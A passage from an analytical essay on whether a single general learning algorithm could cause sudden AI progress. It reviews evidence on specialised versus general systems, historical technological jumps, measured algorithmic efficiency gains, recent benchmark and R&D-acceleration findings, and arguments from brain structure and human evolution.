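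All of these systems are specialised compared with a language model, because they handle only tables. The foundation models performed best because they had learned a better bias from many related tasks.

### One set of settings for many games and robots

Reinforcement learning methods often need an expert to adjust them for each new problem. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested whether one method could work without this adjustment. They applied DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks, including video games and simulated robots, with nearly the same settings for all of them.

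Dreamer trains three networks together. The first learns to predict what will happen after each action, the second estimates how much reward will follow, and the third chooses actions. The third trains mostly on sequences that the first generates, so Dreamer needs less real experience.

The table shows how it compared with methods that researchers had often designed or tuned for the particular benchmark.

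| Benchmark | Tasks | Experience allowed | Dreamer's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari games | 57 | 200 million frames | Better |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 50 million frames | Better |
| DMLab, 3D environments | 30 | 100 million frames | Better, though its rivals had ten times as much |
| Atari with little data | 26 | 400,000 frames | Behind EfficientZero, better than the rest |
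| Robot control from body sensors | 20 | 1 million steps | About equal |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million steps | Better |

Dreamer also became the first method to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. Each agent trained on a single graphics chip for nine days. An earlier system trained on 720 chips for nine days and also learned from recordings of people playing. Dreamer played a version of the game modified to be easier, in which it could craft items with single commands and break blocks faster than usual.

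A large part of Dreamer's generality comes from how it handles numbers. One game may give rewards of 1 and another rewards of 10,000, and a network that learns well with one scale may fail with the other. Dreamer therefore learns to predict a compressed version of each number *x*,

symlog(*x*) = sign(*x*) × ln(|*x*| + 1)

This turns 1 into 0.69 and 10,000 into 9.21, and does the same to negative numbers with the sign reversed. Dreamer also rescales the total rewards it predicts so that they mostly lie between 0 and 1.

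When Hafner and colleagues removed such techniques one at a time, they found that each was critical for some tasks but made little difference on others. Dreamer's generality therefore came from several modest improvements rather than one decisive idea. Its settings weren't completely fixed, since the researchers chose how often it reused past experience based on each benchmark's data limit.

Dreamer still needed a newly trained agent for each task, and Hafner and colleagues leave a single world model for all domains to future work. Dreamer's results are good evidence for a general learning method, especially because it won without a huge amount of computing, but they show little about whether one trained model could do everything.

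### LeCun's case for specialisation

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", but he hopes for more generic ones in the future. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, and objects only to calling such intelligence general.

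Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as their main example. Its designers chose the network and the training for that task, and it became far more accurate than earlier methods. This shows that specialisation can be very successful. But the earlier methods were specialised too, so the comparison doesn't show how a general method would have done with the same data, computation and effort.

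Goldfeder and colleagues argue from biology that an animal suited to many environments never has the ideal combination of traits for any one of them. The analogy is weaker for software, because an animal has only one body, while a large model can hold separate parts for separate tasks. Some language models send each input to only a few of their parts, which the researchers take as a sign that even general models need internal specialisation. They allow that a general system could match a protein specialist if it developed such specialisation. This exception makes their claim hard to refute, because any general model that won could be said to contain a specialist, even though its users would still have a single model that did both jobs.

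LeCun also recalls the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s. Its creators, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, thought it could solve any problem for which it could search through possible answers and recognise a correct one. But the number of possible answers often grows exponentially with the size of the problem, the same difficulty that makes Levin search impractical. Goldfeder and colleagues add that planning is intractable in the worst case, so an agent can gain by considering only the kinds of situation it will actually face. This is a good reason to doubt that one search method will be fast on every problem, but a general learner might still be able to learn from data which kinds of situation to consider.

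Physics provides a stronger case for building in knowledge. LeCun describes networks for predicting fluid flow whose structure mirrors the equations of physics. He also describes work by the astrophysicist Shirley Ho on simulating the early universe. A network can learn what happens inside a small cube of space, and researchers can then apply it to many cubes to simulate a much larger region. This works because the laws of physics are the same in every cube.

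Most of Sutton's examples of failure involved people's theories of how they see, speak or play chess. Those theories were incomplete, so a system that depended on them could improve only so far. Well-tested physical laws are much more reliable, and building them in reduces the data a system needs without limiting it in the same way. Sutton's example from computer vision still includes a few reliable assumptions of this sort.

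### Data, cost and investment

General systems do best when many tasks share structure and developers can pool the data. For example, patterns in one table help with others. General methods also have an advantage when they can practise without limit, as in board games. Specialised knowledge is more useful when a task has little data and related tasks don't help, and the regret bound on Solomonoff induction explains why. LeCun thinks researchers can reduce this advantage in science by pretraining a generic model on data from many sources and then adjusting it with the few results available from a particular experiment.

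A specialised model can be the better choice because it is cheaper to run, even when a general model is accurate enough. Bhaskar and colleagues note that the largest language models require so much computation that their use for explaining chess is limited. A company that needs to make the same simple decision a billion times a day has a good reason to use a small model built only for that decision.

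These comparisons are hard to interpret mainly because general systems have often had far more investment. A fair test of two algorithms would give both the same data, computation and engineering effort, and few of the comparisons come close. OpenAI's o3 had more computation than its specialised rival, and the foundation models for tables were trained on billions more rows than boosted trees ever are. The compression experiments by Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues were better controlled, and in them a model trained on mixed data nearly matched the specialists. Dreamer's results also can't be due to superior hardware alone.

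Higher spending on general systems can distort these comparisons, but developers spend more on them partly because they can spread the cost across many uses. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and is equally useful in 1,000 industries, each industry's share is $1 million. A specialised model with the same budget would have to earn back the full $1 billion in one industry. General systems may therefore keep outperforming specialised ones even if their algorithms are no better for any particular task.

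This weakens the fourth premise of the one-algorithm argument, that the first working version of a new learner would be far ahead of existing systems. If today's general models lead mainly because of their scale, a new learner would need similar scale or a much more efficient way to learn. It might also lose its lead to older systems that use its output, as Leela did to Stockfish. But those older systems would gain abilities from the new learner, so the best systems could still improve sharply even if the new learner didn't stay ahead.

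## How large past algorithmic breakthroughs were

The first version of a new learner could be far ahead of existing systems if it were an unusually large advance. AI Impacts' survey of past technologies gives a rough idea of how often such advances happen.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and chose one or more metrics for each. They collected historical values for each metric and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new value arrived.

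AI Impacts found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress across 38 trends. Many came from short or noisy records, where even a big departure from the trend is not surprising. Twelve of the trends (32%) had a jump that was both clear and worth more than a century. AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper limit because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, counted 12 with a big discontinuity. It supposes that a third of those, or 8% of all the technologies surveyed, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

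Jumps look much rarer when counted by year. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that an average trend had a clear jump of more than a century's worth of progress in about one year out of 1,000. That figure is low partly because some trends cover thousands of years with few records, and most of the jumps happened after 1800. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but 14% of all progress. Grace concludes that large jumps were more common than expected, though still not common.

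The jumps were also concentrated in metrics that few people were trying to maximise for their own sake. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend, but it lost money for years. General ability in AI is more like a technology's overall performance than a single feature, so it should be less likely to jump.

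Nuclear weapons are the closest historical match for the one-algorithm argument. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They relied on a newly discovered physical process and on a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

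Steady progress can also cause a jump when it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually became faster after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly the whole way without stopping, in 1919. The record then jumped by about 350 years' worth of progress. Someone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years' progress. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend. But the contest had existed for just two years, so there was hardly any trend to compare AlexNet with.

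A discovery can also raise the rate of progress, which may matter more than the initial jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new family of materials raised the record by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking.

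### Computation saved by better algorithms

Researchers compare AI algorithms by how much computation each needs to reach the same performance. If an old algorithm needs 10¹⁸ operations and a new one needs 10¹⁷, the new one has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

The gain from a new algorithm may depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of computation. If the new algorithm performs as well with computation *C*/*f*(*C*) as the old one does with *C*, the gain at that budget is *f*(*C*). An improvement is scale-invariant if *f*(*C*) is the same at every budget and scale-dependent if it changes as budgets grow.

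*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of total progress. It fits a formula to published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, predicting a model's loss from its size, training data and date. In the formula, a later date has the same effect as more parameters and data, because algorithms improve over time. The paper estimates that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

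If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, because no pair of models in their data shows a gain even half as large. Over the same period, the physical computation used for training grew by about a factor of a million. They attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to this growth in scale and the rest to algorithms.

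Ho and colleagues also estimated the contribution of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which process text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier words. A transformer can use all the earlier words directly. They put its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

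Ho and colleagues checked whether algorithms improved faster after a particular year and found a pronounced difference only for 2017. They don't consider this strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, and their data were too noisy for them to detect smaller changes.

### Many small improvements and one large one

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small modern transformer, then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function, the way the network records word order, and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). Most of the newer components each saved less than half of the computation.

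Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a gain of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The researchers then added published estimates for three things they hadn't tested:

- 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each input uses only part of the network
- 3-fold for better data
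- 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces

The total came to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their proposed explanation is that the largest improvements save more computation in larger models. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. They also trained a "retro" transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017. For each type of network, they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. The remaining loss closely followed a power law, *A* × *C*⁻ᵅ, where *C* is the number of operations used in training. A larger exponent α means that the remaining loss falls faster as computation increases.

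| Network | *A* | Exponent α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements made after 2017 save about the same proportion of computation at any scale. The LSTM has a clearly smaller exponent, so its disadvantage grows with the computation budget. In the experiments, it needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

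Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 since 2012, made up of three factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2.6 from all the scale-invariant improvements

The second factor reflects a change in advice about how to use additional computation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of it on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. Nobody knows how closely developers followed the earlier advice, so the 3.7 is uncertain too.

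The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. If that is right, a single discovery produced most of a decade's algorithmic progress in training language models. This gives some support to the one-algorithm argument, although the gain did not arrive all at once.

### Why a discovery can look small at first

The fitted curves can show how the transformer's advantage grew. An LSTM trained with *L* operations matches a retro transformer trained with *T* operations when their losses are equal:

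39.7 × *L*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ = 74.9 × *T*⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁹

Solving for *L* and dividing by *T* gives the transformer's advantage:

*L* / *T* ≈ *T*⁰·³³ / 13,000

The exponent 0.33 comes from dividing 0.089 by 0.067 and subtracting 1. If the two exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

| Operations used by the transformer | How many times more an LSTM would need |
| --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 |
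| 10¹⁶ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 280 |
| 10²² | 1,300 |

(The last row is higher than 352 because these curves assume a good balance between model size and data, so they also include most of the 3.7-fold gain.)

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so this advantage grew by about 60% a year without any further discovery. Someone who tested both designs only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement, but not one that seemed likely to transform the field.

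A discovery might not look like an improvement. Suppose a new algorithm only matches the best existing one at today's largest budgets, but its exponent is better by the same proportion. If budgets kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the new algorithm would be about 100 times more efficient than the old one after ten years. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers could easily overlook such an algorithm, because it would do worse than existing methods in small experiments.

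However, if a developer took such an algorithm straight from small tests to a very large budget, its whole advantage at that scale would appear at once.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. These models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison their algorithms don't improve, but they seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. A large gain over an obsolete method therefore doesn't mean that developers are still finding better algorithms.

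### Why estimates of the transformer's gain differ

The two papers' main figures for the transformer, 7.2 and 352, differ by a factor of almost 50. Confusingly, Gundlach and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues with an estimate of 60. That number seems to come from an earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which Ho and colleagues cite. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less computation than a 2014 network to translate English into French equally well.

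Most of the real difference comes from the assumptions in the two models. Ho and colleagues assume that switching to a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, which they estimate at 4.6%. Loss falls so slowly with computation that matching this reduction without the switch would take a 7-fold increase in computation. Under this assumption, the gain grows only slightly with scale, from 6.6-fold at 10²² operations to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues let the two architectures have different scaling exponents, so the gain in their model grows without limit.

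Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted the published results almost as well, so their data can't show whether the exponents change. Their formula also treats general progress over time separately from the switch to transformers. It may have counted some of the transformer's benefit as general progress, which would make the 7.2 estimate too low.

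The estimate of 352 has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 budget is more than 60,000 times larger. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

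Tuning could also have affected the result. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have a better exponent. On the other hand, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and transformers may have a larger advantage on longer text.

Nobody had a practical reason to train an LSTM with 10²² operations, so no direct comparison exists at that scale. The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least across small models, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

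### Reasoning training

The most important change since 2023 is probably reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a language model to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it improved the first reasoning models as much as ten times the pretraining computation would have, although the models cost more to use. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, that gain equals a little over two years of algorithmic progress.

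Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress has sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

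The jump is hard to see in the length of the programming tasks that models can complete. The evaluation group METR measures this by how long the same tasks take a skilled person. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists these results:

| Model | Release | Task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
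| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR had earlier estimated that the length of tasks models could complete doubled every seven months. Extending that trend from GPT-4 gives about 32 minutes for December 2024, so o1 was only about two months ahead of it. For later models, the doubling time fell to three to four months. On this measure, reasoning training seems to have sped up progress with hardly any initial jump.

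The steeper slope may not last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task lengths were growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending and developers can no longer increase that share quickly from a low starting point.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to explore each one to work out its rules and goal. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026.

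By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In that setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

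Part of this rise came from better use of existing models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that similar setup changes tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without new training. But the setup can't explain the whole rise, because Astra scored 62.7% without the adaptation.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose extremely fast, but there is no sensible way to express the rise in years of earlier progress, because the test was new and the first scores were close to zero, so there was no trend to extend. As with the ten-digit sums, the score may also have risen faster than the underlying skills. On METR's measure of task length, models had been improving quickly for years before ARC-AGI-3 existed.

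There is also no sign that a single discovery was responsible. ARC Prize ran a separate ARC-AGI-3 contest for offline programs with public code. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the team Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%. The contest's conditions differed from those for OpenAI's models, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that more than one approach could do well within nine months of the launch.

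### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR also investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). This main estimate came from an index that combines many benchmarks. Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

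This is an increase in the rate of progress rather than a sudden jump. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic makes 1.9 years of progress in one year, which puts it about 11 months ahead of its old trend. If the faster rate continued for ten years, the lead would gradually grow to nine years.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. But companies also use computation to test new ideas, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for growth in this research computation reduces AI's share to less than half.

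Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computation)⁰·⁴⁵, where labour includes work done by AI. Doubling the speed would take 3.5 times as much labour if research computation stayed fixed, but only twice as much if computation also doubled. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic expanded its research computation to keep up with the extra labour, because it had a strong incentive to.

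The slope could keep getting steeper if better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but its evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and some research work is harder to score.

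Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers progress faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the acceleration came from many small improvements or included an algorithmic discovery as important as the transformer.

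## What brains and human evolution show

The human brain is a working example of a general-purpose learner. A machine that could learn everything people can learn would satisfy the first premise of the one-algorithm argument, even if, as LeCun thinks, the brain's generality is an illusion.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, draws a bolder conclusion. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet. He offers the brain as proof, in four steps:

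1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs more or less the same learning algorithm everywhere and starts out with random connections.
2. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome.
3. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
4. The same brain design, without modification, took up farming, science and engineering, which have no straightforward connection with life on the African savannah.

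Byrnes thinks that someone who rejects the first step should still accept the other three, which concern the whole brain.

### Whether the cortex learns from scratch

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised in 2026), Byrnes defines a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its output is no more useful to the animal than random signals until it has learned something. He puts over 90% of the brain's volume in this category, including the cortex and striatum (about 80%) and the cerebellum (another 10%). The brainstem and hypothalamus are useful from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead connects directly to one that makes the mouse run away.

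Learning from scratch is different from starting as a blank slate, because genes still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would meet his definition. So even if the cortex does learn from scratch, its algorithm could be very complicated.

The hypothesis implies that anything useful a newborn can do without having learned it must come from outside the cortex. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But evidence about what babies can do without learning is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues,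 because babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb.

Some structure in the cortex exists before a baby animal sees anything. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in the visual cortex of monkeys with no visual experience already responded to edges at particular angles. Byrnes's hypothesis could still be right, because waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and could serve as training data, though genes would then supply some of the data as well as the algorithm.

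It is hard to tell how far language depends on general learning and how far on specialised knowledge. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, says that human brains have circuits "primed and ready to learn language". Byrnes points out that deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, and takes this as evidence that the brain does much more than imitate. We would also expect this if people are born with a bias towards certain kinds of grammar, which would be specialised knowledge that a general learning algorithm could lack.

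### How uniform the cortex is

The human cortex contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls "cortical uniformity" a popular idea in the field. Byrnes admits that the number of layers varies from three to more than six, that cell shapes differ, and that each area has its own pattern of connections, but he compares these differences to different settings of one algorithm. As evidence, he notes that there is a continuous range of forms between the three-layer and six-layer types. By contrast, two unrelated algorithms, such as one for sorting lists and one for solving logic puzzles, have no series of useful programs between them.

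Experiments on ferrets provide more direct evidence. In the 1980s and 1990s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to edges at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in normal visual cortex. In a later experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and another when they saw a light, showing the light only to the normal side. When the researchers later showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

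Human brains are flexible in a similar way. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

These results show that what a cortical area does depends heavily on its input. But the auditory cortex was not a perfect substitute for the visual cortex, because the rewired ferrets had a less orderly map and less sharp vision than normal ferrets. Both areas also process signals from the senses, and nobody has shown that auditory cortex could take over a different kind of task, such as planning.

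The cortex doesn't learn alone, either. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gives the example that an animal needs its cerebellum to learn to blink at a tone that predicts a puff of air. If there is a pause between the tone and the puff, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its frontal cortex. Learning to fear a tone depends on the amygdala. *General Evolvable Brains*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that general intelligence may come from an unusually large set of mental tools plus simple ways to search for useful combinations of them. In that case, there might be no single algorithm to discover.

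Uniformity also creates a puzzle for Byrnes's argument, because all mammals have a layered cortex. If the cortex's algorithm were enough for science, rats should already have the main ingredient. Another commenter accepts this and suggests that an engineer who understood rat brains might have all the fundamental insights and could simply build a larger version. But size can't be the whole explanation, because by one estimate a species of pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human.

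### How much the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each one carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 750 megabytes.

An adult brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections between some 86 billion neurons. Naming one neuron takes about 36 bits, so listing only the target of each connection would take around 600,000 times the genome's storage capacity. Most of the detailed wiring must therefore come from learning, chance or general rules of growth.

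But this calculation doesn't show that the innate part is simple. A short program can print a million digits of π, and a modest number of genes can build elaborate structures by applying the same rules repeatedly. 750 megabytes is also a lot of room for an algorithm. The code that Goldblum and colleagues used to build and run their networks was about 300,000 times smaller. Much of the genome is unrelated to the brain, but even 1% of it could hold a long list of separate tricks.

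The genetic difference between people and chimpanzees gives a tighter limit. The two genomes differ in about 35 million single letters, as well as in places where whole stretches are missing or added. Recording the positions and values of those letters would take about 40 megabytes. Most of the differences probably have no effect on the brain, and about half arose in the chimpanzee lineage. The changes that matter may therefore be few, but they modified a brain that already worked, so we can't infer from their small number how hard it would be to build that brain.

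### The chimpanzee–human argument

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 6 or 7 million years ago, which is a short time in evolution. Human brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and people have built cities and spacecraft. AI Impacts describes how some people infer from this that if a small evolutionary change produced an enormous gain in what a species could do, a small change to an AI system might produce a similar gain.

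Paul Christiano replies that natural selection hadn't been favouring the abilities in question, since a chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on inventing technology, doing science or adding to a shared culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore have been available for a long time without spreading. Similarly, if breeders select dogs for their coats for a century and then start selecting for speed, the dogs may suddenly get faster, but only because nobody was trying to make them fast before. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily.

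AI Impacts makes a similar reply and adds that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and humans may not be disproportionately better at that than earlier hominids were. Direct selection for humanlike achievements could therefore probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that had humanlike abilities but were somewhat worse at using them.

AI Impacts also considers the possibility that brain size made the difference. If simply enlarging a system brought such large gains, developers would have a strong incentive to use a lot of hardware early, and would be unlikely to leave that improvement until last. Hardware would then produce a sudden gain only if something else changed first, such as the discovery of an algorithm that could use it.

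Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very suddenly, was unconvinced. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), he said it wasn't intuitive to him that the absence of selection for science explains why hominids got better at it so quickly. He later explained that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if people became able to master so many new fields at once, some small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must be enough to produce all those abilities.

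Christiano's reply explains why such a change might have come late, but not why it had such broad effects. Yudkowsky is right that human evolution is some evidence that small changes with broad effects exist. It is weaker evidence that AI developers will find one suddenly, because they may work toward it differently and notice partial successes that natural selection did not favor.

The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* offers an argument in support of Yudkowsky. Evolution changes brains in small steps, so a rapid rise in intelligence means that small changes to the brain produced large gains. The essay treats this as weak evidence for sudden progress in AI. A commenter replies that evolution may have started favouring general intelligence only recently and then made fast but continuous progress. If so, human evolution provides little evidence either way.

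### Ngo's critique

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo separates Christiano's reply into two claims. He gives a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. He gives a 30% chance to the second, that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AI systems.

On the first claim, Ngo compares three reasons why other species have so little culture. Culture may not be useful until an animal's other mental skills are nearly human (40%). It may be useful to a group without evolution favouring it in individuals (45%), since language, for example, needs both a speaker and a listener. Or it may be too complex for other species to acquire (15%). He calls these numbers very rough.

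The first reason would make a sudden gain more likely even under direct selection. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the first failure comes at the tenth copy on average. At 95% it comes at the twentieth, and at 99% at the hundredth. A small improvement in copying can therefore make knowledge last much longer. However, some skills are much easier to copy than others. As animals get better at copying, different skills could begin to last at different times, and total knowledge might grow more smoothly than it would if all skills were equally easy to copy.

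On the second claim, Ngo argues that people also overlook simple ideas. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. Developers also leave most of a neural network's detailed design to training. If they train it on whatever is easiest to measure, they could miss an important ability, much as evolution did.

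This is a good objection to the idea that developers will always find improvements promptly. But Ngo also notes that AI's usefulness might rise smoothly anyway, because people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, whereas an animal has to manage every part of its life by itself. An AI that does half of a job well can therefore be valuable long before any AI can do the whole job. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress.

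### How much culture explains

For most of human history, people had the same brain design as today but no farms or laboratories. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began around 12,000 years ago. Even now, nobody could build a computer without knowledge that other people spent centuries collecting.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that culture was the main cause of the sudden gain in human abilities. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only changes to the genes remain. Human culture preserves some of what each generation learns. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, in the time natural selection makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches later generations, culture would advance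 about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

The estimate assumes that one update in a brain gains at least as much information as one generation of natural selection. Its inputs are guesses, but even if they were wrong by a factor of 100, culture would still be much faster than natural selection.

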